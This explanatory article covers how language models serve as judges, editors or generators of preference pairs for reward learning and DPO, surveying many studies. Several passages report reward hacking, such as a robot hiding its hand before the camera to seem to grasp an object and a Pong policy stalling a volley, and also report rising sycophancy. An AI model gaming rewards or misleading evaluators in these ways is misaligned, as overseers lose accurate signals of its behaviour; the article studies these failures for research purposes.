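# Using language models to edit or generate preference data for reward learning

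## Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward model gives a numerical score to an example of behaviour, called a trajectory. A trajectory may be a robot's sequence of states and actions, the steps an AI agent took through a task, or a single written answer. Developers use the scores to train a second model, the policy, or to select among its outputs. Reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair contains two trajectories for the same task and a label that marks one as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). In early work, people supplied the labels. Language models can now supply the labels, the trajectories or both, and researchers disagree about how best to use them.

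### Why comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, shifting it towards actions that earn more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. But nobody knows how to write a reward for scrambling an egg as a function of a robot's sensors, and a rough approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) proposed learning the reward instead from people who could recognise good behaviour, even if they couldn't demonstrate or define it.

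Their system ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted in a simulated environment and produced trajectories. The system cut these into clips one to two seconds long and showed pairs of clips to a person, who picked the better one, declared a tie, or said that the two could not be compared. It dropped the pairs that could not be compared. A neural network fitted a reward to all the comparisons so far, and the policy trained on that reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post on the same work, adds that the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that the resulting flip was much less elegant.

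Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In the simulated robotics tasks, a network that learned to predict comparisons also worked much better than one that learned to predict totals, though neither was reliably better in Atari games. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological experiments in which people found relative judgments easier and made them with less variation. This is partly because a person who gives absolute scores has to keep a scale in working memory, and the scale drifts. This explanation concerns human memory, so it doesn't directly support using comparisons made by a language model.

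### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into numbers, researchers need an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If example A has reward r(A) and example B has reward r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. For a video clip they summed the reward over all the moments in the clip. For a written answer, the reward model usually gives one score to the whole text.

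Training adjusts the reward model so that the observed labels become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the current reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is σ(1), about 0.73. If the label marks A as chosen, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the label marks B as chosen, the loss is −ln 0.27, about 1.31. The two losses always differ by exactly the reward gap. With a gap of 5, the loss is almost zero if the label agrees with the model and about 5 if it doesn't. A few wrong labels on pairs with large gaps can therefore have a large effect on the learned reward. Christiano and colleagues limited this effect by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the loss on any one pair at about 3.

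The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 1. In a language task, both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so one can add a different constant to the rewards for each prompt without changing any predicted preference. A score of 3 on its own has no fixed meaning, and developers set the scale by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) shifted its rewards so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. A preference label also does not mean that the chosen answer is good. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that every answer may be wrong and that a model can still learn from which one is less wrong.

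### When the policy moves away from the data

A reward model is trained on a limited set of examples and then has to score whatever the policy produces. The difference between the two sets is called distribution shift. Christiano and colleagues observed it when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In the game Pong, some policies trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same volley going indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of what mattered from the early clips, and the policy maximised that part. This is also a case of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward score in ways that do not serve the intended task.

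An obvious remedy is on-policy data, which the policy being trained produces itself, so that the comparisons reflect its current behaviour. Lambert observes that language model practitioners use "on-policy" loosely, for data from the current family of models and not strictly from the latest version.

Fresh data does not prevent every kind of reward hacking. OpenAI's post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Although the clips were on-policy, the evaluators labeled them wrongly because they could not judge depth from the picture. Adding thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue fixed the problem.

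Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text on a large scale. They collected more than 64,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, and then trained a policy against the reward. The team trained its labellers closely, but the labels were still far from unanimous, and researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The policy was penalised for drifting from the starting model, partly to keep its summaries close to the kind that the reward model had seen in training. To test how far they could optimise against the reward, the team trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties and had people judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the predicted quality kept rising while the real quality fell, until the reward was negatively correlated with human preference.

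### Training a policy without a reward model

Many experiments on preference data never train a reward model. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a way to train a policy straight on preference pairs. The usual recipe fits a reward model and then searches for a policy that earns a high reward without straying far from a reference model, normally the one that training started from. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that the ideal solution to this search has a known form: it takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Read backwards, the same equation recovers the reward from the two models:

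r(answer) = β × ln(policy's probability of the answer / reference model's probability of it) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. The last term would take a great deal of computation, but it cancels because it is the same for both answers in a pair and the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between their rewards. The remaining expression replaces the reward in the loss above. Training then raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and the policy also serves as an implicit reward model.

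A DPO policy and an ordinary reward model learn different things from the same pairs. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reported that the DPO policy's implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicitly trained one in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. To find the cause, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same six language models, on the same data and with the same loss, and tested how well each ranked unseen answers. The implicit kind did worse when the answers were paraphrased or translated, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Their explanation is that the implicit reward depends more on the particular words in an answer. Training can raise the reward of one answer but not change, or even lower, the reward of another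 that means the same in different words.

This affects how to read the evidence, because so much of it comes from DPO. Lambert reports that most popular datasets for DPO and related methods are now synthetic, including the preference data for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3. When new synthetic pairs improve a DPO policy, the pairs evidently contained something useful, but a reward model might have learned something else from them. The result is only indirect evidence about reward models, so it matters in every experiment whether the researchers trained a DPO policy or a reward model.

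### Three jobs for a language model

Suppose a company's annual report gives its revenue as $48 million, but a summary of the report gives it as $84 million. A language model can help turn this mistake into training data in three ways.

A language model can act as an AI judge, choosing the better of two summaries when one gets a figure wrong and the other gets it right. The summaries come from another source. AI judges are attractive partly because their labels are cheap. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a leading model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise and more bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce a bias that the labels share.

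A language model can create a preference pair by editing an existing text. Given a report and a summary that misstates a figure from it, the model corrects the summary. The corrected version becomes the chosen example and the original the rejected one. What researchers call contrastive revisions use this arrangement. Nobody has to compare the two summaries, because the label follows from how the pair was made. The model can also do the reverse and deliberately introduce an error into a correct summary.

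The model can also read the report and write a new summary from scratch, or a pair of summaries, with instructions to make one accurate and get the revenue wrong in the other. A model that writes or edits examples is called a generator. The same model can have other roles too. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model both revised answers and chose between them.

Editing seems to be the cleanest of these methods because the two summaries share most of their text, but it can still introduce off-target changes, which are changes nobody asked for. For example, a generator correcting a revenue figure might replace "Revenue was $84 million" with "Revenue was $48 million, according to the figures that the company published in its annual report". The edit corrects the figure but also lengthens the summary, so the pair doesn't show whether the correction or the extra length was wanted.

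A simple reward model might add *a* points for a correct figure and *b* points for longer wording. If the chosen summary has the correct figure and is also longer, it leads by *a* + *b*, and the loss depends only on that sum. A model with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 therefore has the same predicted preference (0.88) and loss (about 0.13) as one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 2, which rewards only length. The two models disagree on a new pair in which the short summary has the right figure and the long one has the wrong figure. The first gives the correct summary an 88% chance of winning, and the second gives it 12%. Adding a thousand more pairs with the same flaw as the original would not help, because both models would fit them equally well.

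Human comparisons have this problem too. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits. Their larger reward model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. When the edits shortened the summary, these rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The team had already restricted the human-written summaries in its dataset to a narrow range of lengths to limit this effect. In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticise the pairs used for DPO more generally, because a label can mix accuracy, style and depth, which leaves the reason for the preference unclear.

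Researchers hold four main views on how to use language models for preference data. Some would have AI judges label the examples that policies already produce, because AI judgment is inexpensive and improves as the models do. Others would label each pair by how it was generated, without a judge. A stricter approach relies on counterfactual edits, which are rewrites meant to change only one feature, so that the reward model learns to ignore spurious features, those that go along with preferred examples in the data but do not make them better. The fourth view keeps people as the source of preferences and lets models at most extend what people have expressed. These groups disagree on four questions. Must a trajectory that a model wrote and nobody carried out be realistic for a reward model to learn from it? Can language models reliably check labels that language models made? Does a reward learned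 from edited or invented examples fit the behaviour it will later have to score? Does better preference data stop reward hacking, or does a policy under enough optimization pressure find another way to a high score?

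## The case for model judges

Supporters of model judges want both examples in a preference pair to be real behaviour, with a language model used only to pick the better one. The reward model then trains on mistakes that policies actually make, and there are no edits that could introduce off-target changes. The judge also doesn't need to be good at writing examples. A model that could not write an elegant summary may still pick the better of two, much as the people in Christiano and colleagues' experiment could pick the better backflip without knowing how to program one.

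### Constitutional AI

Researchers at Anthropic were the first to train a chat assistant with AI feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) tried to make an assistant harmless without any human labels of harm. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and had language models apply them. Under one principle, the better response is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

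The training had two stages. Language models rewrote answers in the first and compared them in the second. In the first stage, the team took an assistant that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. For each prompt, the assistant wrote an answer, then went through four rounds of criticising it in light of a randomly drawn principle and rewriting it. The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm, although the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated. The team then used supervised learning to train a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones. The original and rewritten answers never formed preference pairs. The purpose was to start the second stage with a policy that already behaved fairly well.

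In the comparison stage, that policy wrote two new answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model read the prompt, both answers and one of the principles, then chose between the answers in a multiple-choice format. The team combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and trained the policy against it. Reinforcement learning started from the same policy that wrote the pairs, so the data was close to on-policy, at least early in training.

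The labels were probabilities. If the judge gave answer A a 70% chance of being the better one, the reward model learned to predict 70%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap that exactly fits a label of *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), about 0.85 for a label of 70%. No finite gap fits a label of 100%, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. Probabilities worked much better than all-or-nothing labels, but when the judge reasoned in writing first, it usually ended by naming a winner, which pushed the probability close to 0 or 1. The team therefore clamped these labels to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the fitted gap within about 0.4. Without this limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

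Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants more harmless, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels of harm. This is partly because the instructions had changed. The human labels came from an earlier period, when workers had rewarded evasion. The team later asked the workers who compared the finished assistants to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an evasive one. So the experiment doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people given the same instructions. But a developer can change what an AI judge looks for by rewriting a principle in minutes, which is faster than collecting new human labels.

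Bai and colleagues also tested judges on 438 pairs of answers that the researchers had ranked. Larger models chose the better answer more often, and reasoning before choosing helped them significantly. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters, the largest size in the study, would rival reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. However, policies trained for too long became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful prompts.

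### AI and human labels on the same pairs

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) compared AI and human labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had the language model PaLM 2 relabel pairs of summaries and chat answers that people had already labelled, then trained one reward model on each set of labels and one policy against each reward model. People preferred summaries from the policy trained with AI labels to those of the starting model 71% of the time, against 73% for the policy trained with human labels. For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The AI labels did better on harmlessness, where raters found 88% of the answers harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained with human labels and 64% for the starting model.

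The study still helps explain what makes a judge's labels better or worse, though its figures are dated because PaLM 2 is long out of date. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the team showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Having the judge reason before answering slightly raised its agreement with human labels, while worked examples in the prompt helped only on harmlessness. The size of the judge mattered far more. On summaries, the smallest version of PaLM 2 agreed with the human label 62.7% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the largest 78.0%, which is about as often as people agree with one another.

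The policy trained on the smallest judge's labels still beat the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly worse than the 71% for the largest judge. One likely reason is that random labelling mistakes largely average out.

Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. The small judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10, and the policy trained on that score. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same judge. The researchers suggest this is because a reward model may lose some of the judge's knowledge and suffers from distribution shift as the policy changes.

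### Judges as reward models

Developers have since turned the judge itself into a reward model. A generative reward model is a language model trained as a judge, and it gives its verdict as text, often after written reasoning. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reason about pairs with known labels. They then used DPO to make reasoning that ended in the right verdict more likely and reasoning that ended in the wrong one less likely.

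On new pairs from the training dataset, this judge and a Bradley–Terry reward model were each right about 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the same language model without the extra training. The judge did better than the Bradley–Terry model on unfamiliar data. After both were trained on mathematics, code and logic, the Bradley–Terry model scored about 94% on similar pairs but did worse than chance on the reasoning problems in RewardBench, a general test of reward models. The judge scored 90% on the similar pairs and 87% on the RewardBench problems. Training the judge to imitate only successful reasoning brought almost no improvement on general chat data, so the improvement apparently depended on the contrast with its own failures. The general dataset, UltraFeedback, consists of AI ratings, so there the judge was learning another model's preferences rather than people's.

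Generative reward models may also benefit more from size. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), ordinary reward models are ahead at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improve little by 70 billion, while generative ones improve substantially between 7 and 32 billion. However, the judge that is most accurate on fixed pairs is not necessarily the best one to train with. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used judges of 4 billion parameters to train policies. With a trained judge that reasoned before answering, the policy's Elo rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 reached with an untrained judge at the same step. With trained judges that answered immediately, the policy peaked at 961, compared with 476 for untrained ones.

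NVIDIA uses a generative reward model for its open language models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to assess answers. The judge reads a conversation and two replies, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), it compares every pair of answers that the policy produces for a prompt, so 16 answers would require 120 comparisons. The developers then adjust the scores for length and give good, concise answers a bonus. All of this preference data is on-policy, meaning that the judge scores answers from the model being trained.

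The Swiss open model Apertus is a closer descendant of Constitutional AI. For controversial questions, its developers gave a judge the full text of an eleven-article charter and asked it to score answers by how well they followed the charter. The judge then compared the five best answers in pairs, and the developers trained the policy on the results. *Apertus* (2025) also describes a check on the judge, in which a language model made a good answer worse step by step and the team tested whether the judge's scores followed the known order.

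### Robots and games

The same division of labour works for physical tasks if the judge can tell what happened, for example from a description in words. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Preferences*, wrote rules that turned each run of a simple grid game into a short text, covering whether the agent reached its goal, how many steps it took and any notable events. A language model picked the better of two runs or declared a tie, and a reward model learned from its choices. In a game about fetching a key and opening a door, the policy mastered the task in about 50,000 steps, less than half as many as it needed with the game's own reward. When the researchers also asked in plain language for the agent to drop the key exactly three times before opening the door, it learned to do so. But the reward model in this game received only three numbers: success, steps and key drops. Judging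 was easy because the researchers had already picked out everything that mattered.

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoided handwritten descriptions by using a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. The system repeatedly drew two random images from the policy's attempts and asked the model which came closer to a stated goal, such as folding a cloth diagonally. The model first described and compared the images, and a second prompt then had it turn that analysis into a label. The system discarded pairs when the model did not choose either image. On six of seven simulated tasks, the resulting policies matched or beat policies trained on labels from the task's true reward function.

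This experiment also tested whether comparisons work as well for models as they do for people. When the researchers instead asked the same models to score each image between 0 and 1, the resulting policies did worse on every task than with comparisons. In the drawer-opening task, the learned reward stayed at zero throughout, probably because nearly all the scores were zero. Lee and colleagues had good results with direct scores for text, so the advantage of comparisons may depend on how finely a judge can grade the examples.

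A single image cannot show whether a movement was smooth. In *PrefCLM*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) therefore had several language models each write a program that scores a whole trajectory from the robot's states and actions. The programs use different criteria and weight them differently. The system combines their scores using Dempster–Shafer theory, a method of pooling evidence that allows part of each source's support to stay undecided. Suppose a program scores two trajectories 6 and 4, and the maximum undecided share is set to 0.5. The program then assigns 0.36 to the first trajectory, 0.24 to the second and 0.40 to "undecided". If two programs both assign these values, the combined values are about 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19, so their agreement strengthens the preference for the first trajectory and reduces the undecided share.

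The method performed about as well as reward functions written by experts. In a study with ten users and a real robot, users were more satisfied when they could also tell the system what they wanted. The language models do have to write something here, but the robot still supplies the behaviour. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains robot policies directly on a model's preferences.

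### When both samples are poor

A judge can choose only between the examples it gets. If a robot misses the egg in both attempts, or two answers to a hard question fail in the same way, there may be no meaningful difference between them. The label is then close to random, or it reflects something irrelevant such as length. In Wang and colleagues' image comparisons, the model made more mistakes and more often gave no preference when the two images showed similar progress. Discarding pairs with no preference removes some bad labels, but it doesn't add an example of success.

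One remedy is to draw more samples. If a policy solves a task once in a hundred attempts, the chance that a pair contains exactly one success is about 2%, but the chance of at least one success among 64 attempts is 47%. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) applied this idea in *West-of-N*. They trained a preference model on existing labels, had the policy write 64 answers to each new prompt, and used the preference model to run a tournament among them. They paired the best and worst answers, then trained a new reward model on a mixture of the old and new pairs.

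The table shows what this added on summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy is agreement with human labels on held-out pairs. For the win rate, the reward model ranked 64 answers, and a separate preference model compared the top-ranked one with an ordinary answer from the starting policy. The win rate is how often the top-ranked answer won.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy | Win rate |
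|---|---|---|
| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus pairs of two random samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus the best sample paired with a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus the best sample paired with the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling random pairs of samples made the reward model slightly worse, because the preference model labelled every close pair too, and its mistakes entered the training data. Pairing the best and worst samples instead helped at least as much as adding the same number of human labels. Pace and colleagues attribute this partly to the data being on-policy, since the human-labelled pairs contained answers that their policy was very unlikely to generate. When they repeated the process with an updated policy, the gains on the human-labelled test pairs shrank, but the reward model became better at identifying the policy's own best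 answers.

They also prove that if the preference model's probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, then with enough samples the selected pair has the right label with a probability of at least 1 − 2ε. If ε is 0.1, that is at least 80%. The bound subtracts ε twice because the model may underrate the best available pair and overrate the pair it picks. But the proof assumes that the policy can produce two answers whose order is certain. If people would agree on the order of even the best available pair only 60% of the time, the same reasoning with an ε of 0.1 guarantees just 40%, which is worse than guessing. More samples also help little when success is very rare. If one attempt in ten thousand succeeds, a set of 64 has less than a 1% chance of containing a success.

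Too little contrast can be a problem even when the answers are good. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 with DPO on a dataset that includes 125,000 pairs for which an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, chose the better and worse answers from the outputs of 23 open models of varying size and ability. The developers had first tried to modernise an older recipe with a better judge and newer models to write the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this brought no gains and even produced a worse policy than the old dataset did. The developers fixed this by deliberately lowering the quality of the rejected answers.

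The developers added another 125,000 pairs that needed no judge, in which a large model wrote the chosen answer and a small model wrote the rejected one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compared the two sets by training a policy on each alone. The policy trained on the judged pairs showed less sycophantic agreement, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. The judge may not fully explain the difference, because different models wrote the answers in the two sets.

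## The case for labelling a pair by how it was made

A developer who needs an accurate summary and an inaccurate one can ask a language model to write one of each, then label them by the instructions it was given. This is simpler than sampling from the policy until it produces both and relying on a judge to notice the difference.

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to expect better labels from labelling a pair by how it was made. Judges make many of their mistakes when weighing several qualities at once, such as accuracy against coverage. Language models are much better at carrying out a specific instruction, such as making a summary less complete. Constructed pairs also avoid the problem of two equally poor samples, since the examples differ by design. However, some constructed examples no longer resemble the policy's natural output.

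### What the label takes for granted

The mathematical analysis in *RMBoost* treats the constructed label as the true one. In practice, this holds only if the generator followed the instruction, the intended change is an improvement for this task, and nothing else changed. The summary of the company report shows how each assumption can fail.

Suppose a developer asks for one accurate summary and one that misstates the revenue. The generator gets the revenue right in 90% of the summaries meant to be accurate and wrong in 70% of those meant to misstate it. If these failures are independent, 63% of the pairs come out as planned and only 3% come out reversed. In the remaining 34%, both summaries are right about the revenue or both are wrong. The label still marks one of them as better, so the reward model has to fit the label using some other difference, such as length.

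The generator may also do exactly what it was told and make the summary worse. If the developer asks for a more engaging version, the generator might call the $48 million a triumph, which an investor would not want in a summary. The change may also be irrelevant, as when the generator corrects the revenue but the reader asked why the chief executive resigned. Robotics researchers similarly assume that an imagined trajectory is better than the one the robot carried out.

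Finally, the generator may make off-target changes along with the correction, like the longer wording described earlier. One such change does little harm, but a generator tends to make the same change repeatedly. If it drops the word "unaudited" whenever it corrects a figure, thousands of pairs will favour summaries that leave out a relevant warning.

### Contrasting prompts

One way to build a pair is to give the same model two different prompts. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) did this in *RLCD* with LLaMA, a language model that had not been trained as an assistant. They took about 40,000 conversations and made two versions of each prompt, one with a short description in parentheses of the reply as harmless and the other with a description of it as harmful. The model answered both prompts, and the answer to the "harmless" prompt automatically became the chosen example. They trained a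 reward model on these pairs, then used it to train a policy.

They kept the two prompts nearly identical so that the answers would differ as little as possible in other respects. In their experience, matching the prompts' wording often helped more than strengthening the contrast.

The main comparison was with Constitutional AI, in which a model judges two answers to the same prompt. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the data, people preferred the policy trained on constructed pairs. It scored 5.9 for helpfulness, against 3.1 for the policy trained on judged pairs, on a scale with a midpoint of 4.5. When a 30-billion-parameter model produced the data, both policies scored 4.5.

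Yang and colleagues separated the effect of the labels from that of the answers by keeping the contrasting answers and having the model relabel them as a judge. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the constructed labels to the one trained on the judge's labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the task. With the 30-billion-parameter model, it did so in 36% to 55%, and the judge's labels gave better results for helpfulness and story outlines. The smaller model could write contrasting answers better than it could judge them, but this advantage had largely disappeared in the larger one. Since current judges are far more capable than either model, the experiment is weak evidence for preferring constructed labels today.

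The reward models were also poor at recognising harm. On pairs that people had labelled for harmlessness, the one trained on constructed pairs from the small model agreed with the human label 52% of the time, close to chance, while the one trained on judged pairs agreed only 36% of the time.

*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) objects that a model may misunderstand the instruction, and that random sampling can produce a bad answer even when it understands. A positive prompt therefore doesn't guarantee the better answer. The paper's method adds a score by having the same model evaluate its answers using contrasting prompts. This makes labelling less simple, because it now requires judging the answers.

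Developers still use prompts to create chosen examples. For its safety pairs, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote under a system prompt. It adopted the model's refusals, which also keeps the chosen answers closer to the model's usual style.

### A stronger model against a weaker one

A developer can also vary the model. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, used the rule of thumb that a larger model with more and better examples in its prompt will write the better answer. They had five combinations of prompts and LLaMA models, ranging from 7 to 30 billion parameters, answer 10,000 questions. They then labelled the answers based only on which combination had written each one.

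The team acknowledged that this rule was often wrong. The errors made training unstable, so they added two filters. One removed answers with phrases such as "I don't know", along with pairs whose chosen answer was suspiciously short. The other kept a pair only if a reward model trained on data from the question site Stack Exchange scored the chosen answer higher.

After filtering, about 13,700 pairs remained. A reward model trained on them agreed with human preferences about helpfulness 65.2% of the time, the same as one trained on 11,738 human comparisons. Without the phrase and length filter, agreement fell to 55.5%, below the 59.4% achieved by always choosing the longer answer. The rule of thumb therefore depended heavily on the filtering.

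The team also tested the rule by having GPT-4 compare the generators' answers with those of another model, Alpaca. The 7-billion-parameter model, prompted with three carefully written examples, won 52 of 160 comparisons, while the 30-billion-parameter model, prompted with five ordinary examples, won 39. Labelling by size alone would have ranked these two generators in the wrong order.

### How two weak answers can improve a stronger model

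In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement that the chosen answer be good. They argue that a policy can learn from the difference, or delta, between two answers even if it could already write something better than either. Imitating an answer moves a model towards it, including its flaws, whereas training on a preference pair moves the model in the direction from the worse answer to the better one, and it can continue beyond both.

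The first demonstration of this used a feature that is easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 sections per answer. After training to imitate answers with three sections, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three sections beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of sections had almost no effect. The policy had learned to add sections but not when to stop, so the same mechanism can exaggerate an unwanted difference between the answers in a pair.

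Geng and colleagues also prove that learning from two weak teachers can work in a simple classifier. In this setting, each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the ideal one. Let α be the cosine of this angle, so that 1 means perfect accuracy and 0 means guessing. A student with α₀ learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher, with α_c, to those of a worse teacher, with α_r. With enough dimensions and a suitable length of training, the student is very likely to improve if

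(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) > α₀ × overlap.

The left side is the useful signal, which is the difference between the teachers multiplied by a term that shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's errors.

Suppose the student has an α of 0.8 and the teachers have 0.5 and 0.4. The student is then right about 80% of the time, and the teachers 67% and 63%. The left side is 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, so the overlap has to stay below 0.045. If the errors point in unrelated directions, the overlap is typically about 0.25 in size in ten dimensions, but only 0.008 in 10,000, so unrelated errors rarely exceed the limit in a large space. The argument is weaker if the teachers differ in a systematic way that matches one of the student's faults.

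The main experiment used Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at the stage before preference training. For every prompt, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected one. DPO on these pairs raised Tülu's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 data, with answers from much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments, raised it to 63.0. The two Qwen models averaged only 57.5 and 45.8.

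The label based on model size agreed with GPT-4o's choice on 80.5% of the pairs. Replacing the size-based labels with GPT-4o's gave an average of 62.9, so correcting the apparent mistakes brought no overall benefit. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results generally improved as the quality difference between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off.

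A positive difference did not always help. Training Tülu to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made it worse, and the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid good behaviour, because even the rejected answers were much better than its own.

*Olmo 3* adopted the method for its reasoning model after further training to imitate reasoning written by Qwen3 32B had made the model worse. The same texts became useful when paired with worse answers. The training used DPO without a separate reward model, as did the experiments by Geng and colleagues.

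### Other differences between the models

If a larger model wrote every chosen answer, the label records which model wrote each answer as well as which answer is better. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested how much of the benefit in mathematics comes from choosing correct answers over incorrect ones. The researchers trained a policy with DPO on each of the four combinations of correct and incorrect answers as chosen and rejected. The best and worst combinations differed by only 1.1 points, and even pairs of two incorrect answers improved the policy. Correctness evidently accounts for only part of what a policy learns from such pairs.

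Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why a fixed pair of generators can give away the label. Suppose the larger model has some feature in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r. The accuracy of guessing the label from that feature alone is

½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|.

For example, if the larger model names a source for its revenue figure in 80% of summaries and the smaller model in 30%, one can guess the label correctly 75% of the time without checking any figures. More pairs from the same two models will not change this. Drawing the answers from many models can weaken the pattern, because a model with a given habit will sometimes write the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one.

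In the team's data, Qwen3 4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3 0.6B in 82% of pairs. In a dataset with several generators and an AI judge, the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs. Two pairings of OLMo 2 models showed no such length bias, but formatting could still reveal which model wrote an answer. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting features separated the chosen and rejected answers perfectly for one pair of generators and fairly well for another.

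These differences accompanied worse training results. DPO on the judged dataset raised the average score of a small OLMo 2 model by 4.8 points. When the answers to the same prompts came from single pairs of generators, the average change was −0.1. Curci and colleagues then used nine generators, still without a judge. This improved on the single pairs for three of the four policies they trained, but the results remained well below those with judged data.

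Curci and colleagues' findings conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the performance of judged data using one pair of generators. Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic differences and retrain, so they haven't proved that these differences caused the poor results. But their experiments show that the success with Tülu does not carry over to every policy and dataset.

The pairs used for Olmo 3 test more directly whether anything else changed. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often a model gives a correct answer to a factual question and then abandons it when the user objects. The Olmo model did this 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Training only on pairs in which Qwen3 32B's answer was preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's gave a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels lowered it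 to 0.6%.

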